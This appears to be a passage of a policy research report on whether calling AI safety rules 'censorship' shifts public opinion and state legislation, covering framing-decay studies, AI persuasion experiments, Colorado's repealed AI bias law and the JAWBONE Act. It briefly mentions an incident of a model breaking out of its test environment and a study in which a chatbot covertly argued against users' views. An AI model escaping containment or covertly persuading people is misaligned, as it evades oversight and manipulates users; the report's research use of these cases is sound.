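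The August script began with current harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered the incident, possible catastrophes, and finally the proposed rules. Engagious had expected the early topics to make the later warnings believable, but had not foreseen the need for a real incident. It reports that the sequence worked with liberal and conservative men and women, though conservatives accepted regulation "grudgingly". Some liberals doubted that regulation would work, because companies might flout the rules or the government might enforce them badly.

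The effect on support for policy is less clear. In July, participants already supported the six proposals that Engagious tested, which included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The incident made the danger more believable, but there may have been little opposition left to overcome. A model breaking out of its test environment is also a good argument for testing and incident reporting, but it gives almost no reason to make companies summarise their training data. The fraud frame supports that rule more naturally.

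The groups were small, as focus groups generally are, and Engagious does not report how many people took part. Besides adding the incident, Engagious replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had scored poorly, with one that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Without random assignment, any of these changes, or a difference between the July and August groups, could explain why the August script was more convincing.

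The opposing script praised AI's benefits but did not accuse anyone of censorship. Engagious did not test a script about officials deciding what a chatbot may tell people. Such a script would have given conservatives in these groups, who were already wary of bureaucracy, a reason for that wariness.

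## How long the effects last

Researchers measured most of the framing effects reported so far soon after showing people a frame. A legislature may vote on an AI bill months after a critic first calls it censorship, and by then much of the effect may have faded.

Retention is the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later date. Suppose the censorship frame initially lowers support for a rule by six percentage points. If the people who read it are still two points below the control group a month later, one-month retention is 33%.

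### Measuring what remains

To measure retention, researchers ask for opinions right after people read the frame, then invite the same people back and ask again. They have to compare the groups again at the second survey, because other events can also change opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support is 70% in the control group and 64% in the group that read the censorship frame. During the next month, a scandal at a state agency lowers the control group's support to 66%, while the other group stays at 64%. The effect has shrunk from six points to two, even though support in the group that read the frame did not change.

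The ratio is also noisy because both numbers in it are uncertain. With 500 people per group, a measured gap of two points at follow-up could mean that the effect has vanished or that it has grown.

Dropout can also make the effect seem to last longer than it did, because people alarmed by the censorship frame may be more willing to answer a second survey about AI than people unmoved by it. Researchers can give more weight to returning participants who resemble those who left, or recalculate the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts. Neither method fully replaces the lost answers.

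Participants also hear other messages between surveys. If a committee chairman accuses a state of censorship on television that month, some of the control group will hear the frame too. Their support may fall and close the gap, so retention will look low even though nobody has forgotten anything. An effect can also last longer because people go on to read material that agrees with the first frame, as they apparently did in the health care experiment by Druckman and colleagues. That effect is real, but it comes partly from the later reading.

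In *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015) tried to track both dropout and outside exposure to the issue. They showed 296 Dutch adults articles for or against spending more on care for the elderly and followed them for six weeks. They report losing 6% of participants, but the group sizes in their results add up to 246 at the last survey, which would be a loss of 17%. About 24% thought they had seen news about the elderly in the meantime, but not the arguments in the articles, and hardly anyone had discussed the subject. A similar study of AI rules today would probably find far more outside exposure.

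### Delayed measurements of framing effects

Early experiments produced conflicting results on whether framing effects last. Lecheler (2010), in *Framing politics*, noted that most had a single delayed measurement, with little justification for the length of the delay.

In *Getting real*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) measured the effects of a news frame on 625 people after one day, one week and two weeks, and found them "surprisingly persistent". The effects lasted longest among people with moderate political knowledge. The usual explanation is that people who know little about politics don't absorb the argument well enough to keep it, while people who know a lot have other beliefs to return to.

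In the 2015 experiment on elderly care, some participants read a single article, either favourable or unfavourable. On a scale from 1 to 7, the gap in opinion between the two groups was 0.45 points at first, 0.13 after two weeks, and gone after six. That means 29% of the initial gap remained after two weeks, but the groups were small. The margin of error on the two-week gap is about 0.36 points, so the effect could have vanished by then or hardly shrunk at all. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

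In Chong and Druckman's 2010 work on opinion over time, effects usually faded within days or weeks, except among people who had processed the message carefully. People who form a judgment as they read can later recall that judgment without remembering the arguments. A voter who decides an AI bill is dangerous when first hearing it called censorship is more likely to keep that opinion than one who only remembers that somebody complained about the bill.

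### Advertising and opinion articles

Alan Gerber, James Gimpel and colleagues tested television ads during Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign, and reported the results in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). The campaign let them randomise when advertising started in each media market and how much of it ran, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. The ads strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect largely disappeared within a week or two. Seth Hill and colleagues later studied advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in state and congressional races in 2006, and concluded that lasting effects are unlikely unless people pay close attention.

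The effects of opinion articles seem to last longer. For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned members of the public and policy professionals to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. The articles shifted readers' opinions on their subjects by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers could still measure effects a month later.

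Several things could explain the difference. An opinion article gives reasons and facts in detail, whereas a television ad lasts seconds. The readers were also taking part in a survey, so they had more reason to finish the article than a viewer has to watch an ad. Perry's voters, by contrast, kept receiving other messages during the campaign. A voter who hears a bill called censorship on the news is more like the Texans, while an activist who reads a long essay on the subject is more like the survey participants.

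### Conversations with AI

Recent experiments on persuasion by chatbots include some of the longest follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. But these experiments don't measure the effect of framing. A chatbot can supply dozens of facts and answer objections, so people may change their minds because they have learned something.

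In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with participants after a longer delay, five to ten months after the conversations and in most cases about ten. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI retained 14% of its effect, and the human persuaders retained 5%.

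The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, and about 31% of the original participants did not return. But they calculated both the immediate and later effects using only the people who returned, so the fall is not simply due to a change in who answered. Participants in the AI and human conversations also returned at similar rates.

Effects on behaviour faded too. In a separate experiment, an AI system increased the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 14.7 percentage points more than canvassers did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. If support for AI bills follows a similar pattern, a campaign would have to ask people to write to a legislator soon after persuading them.

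*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 3,160 registered voters used a custom chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved other participants by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

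Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while the covert arguments had reached people at various times over two months, so decay may explain part of the tenfold difference. But if only 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, it would still be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect. The covert arguments were also short and infrequent, and four in ten participants in that group never encountered one.

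In an earlier test in the same project, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which spoke favourably of it to some of them. The chatbot's effect on opinion fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks.

| Evidence | What people received | Time since exposure | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber and colleagues | Television advertising | One to two weeks | Little or none |
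| Lecheler and colleagues | One news article | Two weeks | 29%, very uncertain |
| Lecheler and colleagues | One news article | Six weeks | None detected |
| Velez and colleagues | A conversation about social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Coppock, Ekins and Kirby | One opinion article | One month | Still measurable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A conversation with GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
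| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A conversation with AI | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A conversation with a human persuader | Five to ten months | 5%, not detectable |

### Half-life and the shape of decay

Researchers can summarise retention as a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. This assumes exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion of what is left every day. The effect after t days is then

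E(t) = E₀ × 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where E₀ is the immediate effect and h is the half-life in days. If 40% remains after 30 days, then 0.5^(30 ÷ h) = 0.4. Taking logarithms gives

h = 30 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.4) ≈ 22.7

The half-life is about 23 days, and the effect loses about 3% of its remaining size each day.

That figure is reliable only if the effect decays exponentially, and two measurements aren't enough to test that. Many curves pass through 100% on the first day and 40% on the thirtieth. In the second column of the table, the effect decays exponentially. In the third, it drops quickly to 40% and stays there. In the last, 15% of the effect is permanent and the rest decays with a half-life of 17 days.

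| Days after exposure | Steady decay | Fast drop to a lasting 40% | Lasting 15%, the rest decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 74% | 46% | 72% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60 | 16% | 40% | 22% |
| 90 | 6% | 40% | 17% |
| 300 | 0% | 40% | 15% |

A researcher who measured only at the start and after 30 days would get the same results in all three cases. The difference matters for legislation because if the censorship frame lowered support for a bill by six points in January, the remaining drop 90 days later could be 0.4 points, 2.4 points or one point. To tell the curves apart, researchers need at least a third measurement, preferably several months after the first.

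The two experiments on conversations with AI give a rough version of that third measurement. If 40% of the effect had survived each month, about 0.01% would have been left after ten months. Instead 14% was left, which suggests that the decay slows down and that some of the change may last. But this comparison combines results from different models, issues and participants, and the 14% could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, based on the confidence interval for the later effect.

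Psychology gives a reason to expect some effects to fade quickly and others to last. *Fleeting, fading, or far-reaching?* (Baden and Lecheler, 2012) argues that a framing effect persists only if it leaves lasting traces in what a person knows. A frame that merely brings an idea to mind should lose its influence quickly, since people soon stop thinking about the idea but take much longer to forget something they have learned.

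The censorship frame can both remind people of free speech and lead them to believe that officials will control chatbots. On this account, the reminder should fade within days, while the new belief could last until something corrects it. In another experiment, Lecheler found that framing changed opinion by altering both people's beliefs and the importance they gave them, and that the change in beliefs mattered more. If this holds for AI, the most durable part of the censorship charge may be its factual claim, which a supporter of the rule can check against the rule's text.

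### Repetition

A decay curve shows how an effect fades after one exposure, but opponents have been making the censorship charge since 2024, and some voters have probably heard it dozens of times.

Repeated exposure could sustain an effect even if the effect of each exposure fades. Suppose hearing AI safety rules called censorship once lowers support by six points, 40% of that drop remains after each month, and people hear the charge monthly. If the effects add up, the drop will eventually reach ten points just after each exposure and shrink to four just before the next. Two months after the last exposure, it will be 1.6 points. On these assumptions, a campaign can lower support for years without changing it permanently.

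However, the effects may not build up with repeated exposure. In *What a difference a day makes?* (2013), an experiment with 1,324 people, Lecheler and de Vreese found that seeing the same frame again did not systematically strengthen its effect, although it could when the gap between exposures was short. In an earlier version of this work, Lecheler wrote that repetition consolidates opinions more than it intensifies them. One reason may be that a second exposure restores what people have forgotten since the first.

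The 2015 experiment on elderly care found stronger effects with more exposures. One group read a single article, and another read four with the same slant, one each on the first day, the next day, a week later and two weeks later.

| Gap between favourable and unfavourable frames (1 to 7 scale) | One article | Four articles |
|---|---|---|
| After the first article | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks after the start | 0.13 | 1.12 |
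| Six weeks after the start | −0.05 | 0.48 |

After four articles the gap had more than doubled, to about one standard deviation. Four weeks after the last article, 43% of that gap remained, close to the share of the effect that remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. This is the best evidence here that repetition makes a framing effect larger and longer-lasting.

Most of the growth came from the unfavourable articles. They lowered support by a further 0.41 points over the two weeks, while the favourable ones raised it by 0.21, a change too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern might help opponents of AI rules, since the censorship frame is also unfavourable. But Lecheler and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the two changes differed, and each group had fewer than 75 people.

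Their finding about political knowledge is weaker still. They report that the effect of four articles lasted six weeks only among people with moderate knowledge, but the estimated effects were almost identical for those with low, moderate and high knowledge, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48. Only the estimate for the moderate group was precise enough to be statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that the groups differed.

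Repetition also has to reach people and hold their attention. In the field experiment on universal basic income, weekly surveys over the treatment period showed no sign that the effect of the covert arguments was building up. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Many voters who hear "censorship" briefly in a story about something else may be in a similar position. Voters who choose news outlets that make the argument at length are closer to the Dutch participants who read four articles.

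Repeated messages can also annoy people. Lecheler and colleagues cite research on persuasion in which agreement began to fall after as few as three repetitions. They suspect that people tolerate more repetition in news than in advertising because a news article seems less like an attempt to persuade them.

No experiment in this report lasted long enough to simulate years of accusations. Panel surveys suggest that repeated one-sided coverage can strongly influence opinion, but researchers running them can't randomly assign what people watch. Opinion on AI rules shows no clear cumulative effect. Support for government testing hardly changed between the two Maryland surveys, though it might have risen without the accusations.

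A field experiment could measure the effect of further repetition. Researchers might pay people to read a weekly news digest for six months and randomly vary how often it included an article calling an AI rule censorship, from never to every week. They could then survey participants one, three and six months after the last issue. The experiment could not measure the effect of accusations that participants had already heard, because no control group has gone the past two years without hearing them.

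## Whether legislators respond

A change in public opinion affects an AI rule only if legislators act on it. Legislators may react to the censorship charge even when few voters have heard it, because they hear it directly from lobbyists, party leaders and lawyers. The charge could influence a bill in at least five ways.

| Route | How the censorship frame would work | What would be evidence of it |
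|---|---|---|
| Voters' opinions | Voters turn against the bill and their representatives follow | Support falls in polls before it falls in the legislature |
| Beliefs about voters | Legislators think voters have turned against the bill, whether or not they have | Legislators' guesses about opinion differ from polls |
| Party signals | A party leader calls the bill censorship and members fall in line | Votes split by party after the leader speaks |
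| Legal risk | Legislators expect a court to strike the bill down | Amendments remove the parts a court might reject |
| Lobbying | Companies use free speech to argue against a bill they dislike for other reasons | The argument appears in testimony and in companies' proposed amendments |

Most research on these routes concerns issues other than AI. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians in setting their agendas, and that politically engaged partisans in their states influence them more than other constituents do. Calling AI safety rules censorship could therefore matter even if it barely moved the average voter, provided it stirred up activists. But the study measured which issues legislators take up, not which side they take.

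Elected officials can also be wrong about what voters want. Earlier studies found that they may underestimate how many of their constituents support action on climate change. Pereira and colleagues (2025) invited officials to a climate webinar and gave some of them data on local opinion. On average, the data did not make officials more interested. But American officials who received it did respond more to local opinion, showing more interest and more willingness to commit to cutting emissions where public support was higher. If legislators respond the same way on AI, sending them a poll would help supporters of a safety rule mainly where the rule is already popular.

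Lobbyists seem to gain from showing that the public is with them. In *Information, politicization and reputation*, Stevens and Willems studied 158 interest groups across 65 issues before the European Commission. Evidence of public support generally gave groups more influence over the agenda than expert information did. This may be one reason advocacy groups commission polls such as FIRE's, though the finding may not apply to American legislators, who face voters, unlike the Commission.

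### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all in the country. This is the best experiment on how legislators respond to descriptions of AI, but it did not test the censorship frame. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff 2024) gives a short account of it.

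Each office received one of six emails at random, which combined three kinds of content with two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, background on the think tank. The frame stressed either technological competition or ethics. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

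The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%. Their later summary gives 30% for stories. These are relative increases, not percentage points.

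In both parties, the two frames did equally well. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

The experiment measured attention rather than support, so frames may still matter to legislators. An aide might click on an email because it is alarming, or to argue with it. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly anyone was calling AI rules censorship.

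Other email trials suggest that stories help. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use policy, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state lawmakers who had already championed the issue. If the result carries over, a bill's sponsor would benefit from bringing a fraud victim to the hearing. Opponents of a ban on certain outputs might find an artist whose work the ban would stop, but opponents of a rule requiring training-data summaries would have more trouble finding someone it had silenced.

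Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied legislators' positions on actual bills. He explained on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he briefed about 75 legislators on bills from a set of 16, with random assignment of who heard about which bill. According to the podcast's summary of this research, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow them when they change position.

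Legislators talk to each other, which makes it harder to test how they respond when a bill is called censorship. If one member hears the claim and repeats it in the caucus room, members of the control group can hear it too. Researchers could assign whole states to each message instead, but fifty states is a small sample.

Surveys of legislators are limited by how few of them reply. By the formula used earlier for voters, revealing a three-point shift from 70% support takes two groups of about 3,680. The 7,355 legislators whom the Schiffs later contacted would have been just enough if all had replied, but only 129 offices did. Split into two groups, 129 replies could reliably reveal only a shift of about 23 points or more.

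### What legislators said in a survey and in hearings

Those 129 answers are still among the few direct measures of what legislators think about AI rules. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) collected them from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. The response rate was about 2%, and 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

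Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant gap between the parties. The parties differed more about how to regulate.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |
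| Risks outweigh benefits when police use AI | 51% | 18% |

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. Republicans also ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to on AI. They may therefore be more receptive to arguments from companies, which would help xAI more than FIRE.

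There is less evidence about local officials. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who found support among local policymakers in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters. This is only weak evidence that they would support rules on AI use.

Jacobson and colleagues also read the hearings and floor debates on AI laws that three states enacted between 2019 and 2022. They describe arguments about racial bias, trade secrets, surveillance and burdens on business. The censorship charge seems to have appeared in statehouses later.

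In the hearings, legislators did respond to how a bill was described. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that predicts whether defendants will return for trial began partly as a measure against racial bias. Opponents called the bias theoretical and the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Its Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, then stressed transparency instead, saying that legislators needed to see inside the black box. After the sponsor's side dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, the bill passed unanimously.

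Idaho's Republican legislature adopted a law that opens documents about software used by the state's courts to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A company that made xAI's objection to California's training-data law would have lost there. But Idaho was regulating software that its own courts use, and the bail industry, which the software threatened, helped draft the bill.

In Illinois, a 2019 bill that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their interviews, and ask for their consent, passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a small block of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race, even though the requirement had no enforcement behind it.

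These cases include only bills that passed, so they can't show how often a hostile description defeats a bill. Whenever a bill's description changed, its text changed too, and legislators may have been reacting to the text. Still, the parties came together on transparency and split over race, so it is unsurprising that the fiercest argument over a state AI law was about discrimination.

### Colorado's law before the lawsuit

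Colorado's 2024 law SB 24-205 placed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide who gets things like jobs, loans and insurance. It also required them to assess and manage risks, notify consumers and report certain problems to the attorney general.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in May 2024, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and asked for amendments at once. He soon formed a working group to propose them. For two years he urged legislators to revise the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), and legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

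### The speech claim arrives

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before that date. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) adds due process and the limits on how far a state may burden interstate trade.

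In its complaint, xAI (2026) said that Colorado's SB 24-205 was "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law" but an effort to build the state's views into AI systems. The company claimed that Colorado forbade developers to produce speech the state disliked and compelled them to conform to a "State-enforced orthodoxy" on controversial topics.

The censorship charge only partly fits the law, because the duty of care concerned decisions about people. But a developer might have to change what a general model produces to keep businesses that use it from discriminating, and people can disagree about what counts as discrimination, and so about which changes the law requires.

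The Justice Department then joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which restricts how far a state may treat people differently because of traits such as race and sex. This objection is separate from xAI's speech claims. Outside court, the department's language was closer to xAI's. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* quotes Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, as saying that the law would coerce companies into making products that advance a "radical, far left worldview".

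Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was already sceptical of the law, and within weeks he, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27. The state may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session. Chung did not rule on xAI's speech claims.

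### What Colorado repealed

The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by a reported 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on May 14. With so few votes against it, most members of both parties must have supported it.

The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the notices to the attorney general. Bloomberg Law adds that it leaves out the bias audits and a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion that the Justice Department had challenged. Most of what remains is disclosure:

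- Developers must give the businesses that use their systems technical documentation, including the categories of training data, known limitations and harmful uses.
- Businesses must tell consumers before they use AI to materially influence an important decision about them.
- If the decision goes against a consumer, the business has 30 days to explain it and the part that AI played.
- Consumers can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

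Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The law does not cover systems that merely provide information in ordinary language, so it excludes the chatbot answers that most resemble speech.

### Why the legislature acted

Cost is the most likely main cause. Polis complained about compliance burdens nearly two years before xAI sued, and the working group's proposals led to the new law, which dropped the expensive provisions. The June 30 deadline also gave legislators a reason to act in May, whether or not xAI sued.

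The influence of lobbying on legislators is difficult to separate from that of cost, because industry was also complaining about cost. At 2021 hearings on an earlier Colorado bill, which limited insurers' use of algorithms, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for sweeping changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Democrats passed that bill over Republican opposition. In 2026, both parties gave industry much of what it wanted.

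The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the April 27 order had already removed the risk of enforcement for companies, so legislators who cared only about the lawsuit could have waited for the court. They also could not be sure that repeal would end the case. Jenner & Block interprets the Justice Department's involvement as a possible first step in a wider campaign to block state AI laws in court, since Congress had not passed a law blocking them.

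Federal pressure may have contributed to the removal of the law's diversity provision, but that provision was part of the law's rules on discrimination and would probably have been removed with them anyway.

The censorship charge seems unlikely to have been what persuaded legislators, because they made duties to publish and explain the centre of the new law. Those duties are the plainest case of compelled speech, so legislators persuaded by the charge would have had good reason to remove them. The charge may still have contributed through legal risk, since a First Amendment suit supported by the federal government looks more threatening than a complaint about paperwork. It may also have given some Republicans a better reason to vote for repeal than cost alone, but the vote was 34 to 1, so repeal did not depend on it.

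There is no sign that voters influenced it. Most likely, the governor and industry had largely won the argument over cost before anyone raised free speech, and the lawsuit made delay less attractive.

The accusation continued after the repeal. In July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's, which the state had already repealed. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that as of October 8 xAI's suit was continuing, enforcement remained suspended, and Weiser was preparing to hold a hearing on rules for the new law. If xAI challenges the new law too, it will have to rely much more on the compelled speech argument, because the new law no longer contains the duty xAI called orthodoxy.

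### California's SB 53

California followed a similar path to a disclosure law for frontier AI, without a speech lawsuit against the bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security, but he did not object on free-speech grounds.

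Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, much as Polis had, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not include the earlier duty of care.

Both states moved from a standard of conduct toward disclosure, and both had Democratic governors who worried about the design of the first version. California made this change without a lawsuit from xAI or intervention by the Justice Department, which is a reason to doubt that Colorado's change depended on either. But two cases are too few to be sure, and the laws covered different harms.

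Free speech arguments could still threaten SB 53 in court. Transformer lists it among the laws most exposed if xAI wins its appeal over California's training-data law. A legislator in another state who wants to copy SB 53 has to consider that risk, whatever voters think.

### The failed moratorium

The largest attempt to stop state AI laws relied mainly on arguments other than censorship. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them as part of a budget bill. Supporters complained of a patchwork of state rules and warned that it would help China. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other critics answered that states needed to be free to protect children, musicians and consumers. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Lima-Strong (2025) points out in *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy* that the decision left room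 for states to do more.

The final vote overstates the opposition, because senators who had favoured the moratorium had little to gain from voting for it once it was sure to lose. Hosts of a podcast from the legal news site Lawfare described the moratorium's collapse as a quick "vibe shift" in response to public narratives about AI. Those narratives may have mattered, but the dispute was also about who should hold power, and several Republicans had laws in their own states to defend.

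A second attempt, late in 2025, also failed. Since then the administration has relied more on ideological arguments. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, that the administration defends its plan for a federal standard partly by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states, naming Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act. The label fits the RAISE Act poorly because that act concerns the safety of frontier models.

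Congress had not accepted the censorship charge by autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The committee that approved it evidently did not consider these duties censorship, though the bill was still far from becoming law.

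### A bill against government pressure

Congress has made more progress on complaints that officials privately pressure companies to suppress speech. In June 2026 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act, which covers broadcasters, online platforms and providers of AI systems.

The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing a company into a "content action". For an AI system, that means adding, altering or removing information it generates, or limiting someone's interaction with it. Coercion means taking, threatening or implying an unfavourable action. A court would consider the official's tone, whether the agency regulates the company, whether the message was private and whether the company ended up acting against its own policies.

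The bill protects only lawful expression that the First Amendment covers. It exempts lawful investigations and enforcement, but an official claiming the exemption would have to prove that it applied. People whose speech suffered could sue for damages, and so could state attorneys general on their behalf.

The bill also deals with the difficulty of proof that has defeated earlier lawsuits. A court could allow up to 30 days of limited evidence-gathering before deciding whether to dismiss a case, and could extend that period by the same length. Agencies would have to log many of their communications with companies about expression. A person could sue even if the attempted censorship failed, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* (Senate Commerce Committee).

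Supporters of the JAWBONE Act include groups that disagree about AI regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for JAWBONE* (2026) quotes the American Civil Liberties Union, which mentioned AI providers by name, and the Knight Institute, which defends California's training-data law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked the sponsors in *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (McKinney, 2026). AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* calls the bill a sensible start.

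The Senate Commerce Committee approved the proposal to restrict "jawboning" on September 16 by 18 votes to 10. Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that three Democrats joined the Republicans. Republicans pointed to the earlier dispute over social media, and Democrats to threats by Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, against broadcasters' licences. In the polls, too, people seemed to worry most about censorship when the other party was in power.

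The agreement broke down over AI. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have removed the government's log of its communications and the references to communications with AI providers. She gave the example of an Energy Department employee asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. She argued that because Congress has set no federal standards for AI, the employee could not claim to be enforcing a law and might be sued.

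Her example is somewhat stronger than it first looks. The Energy Department has power over many companies, the bill covers implied threats, and an official could not escape liability by sincerely believing that the speech was unprotected. A cautious employee might therefore decide not to make the call, even though a polite request is not coercion and some instructions for making weapons may not be protected speech.

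Cruz said he disagreed with her interpretation. He described the bill as a barrier to officials who remove opinions under the "phony pretense of safety or national security", which is close to how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the old AI Safety Institute. The amendment lost 15 to 13. The 18 votes for the bill had included three Democrats, so the committee appears to have split along party lines on AI but not on the bill.

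The committee also narrowed the enforcement exemption, which had originally included state law, to federal law. The bill would still restrict only federal officials, so California, Illinois and Colorado could keep enforcing their AI laws. Its effect on federal safety work is less clear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements and discusses their safeguards with developers, and some of those discussions would probably have to go into the log. Logging them would address part of the House Republicans' complaint about secret influence, but it would also make companies and testers more guarded with one another. Cruz promised to work with Cantwell on how the bill applies to AI before the full Senate considers it.
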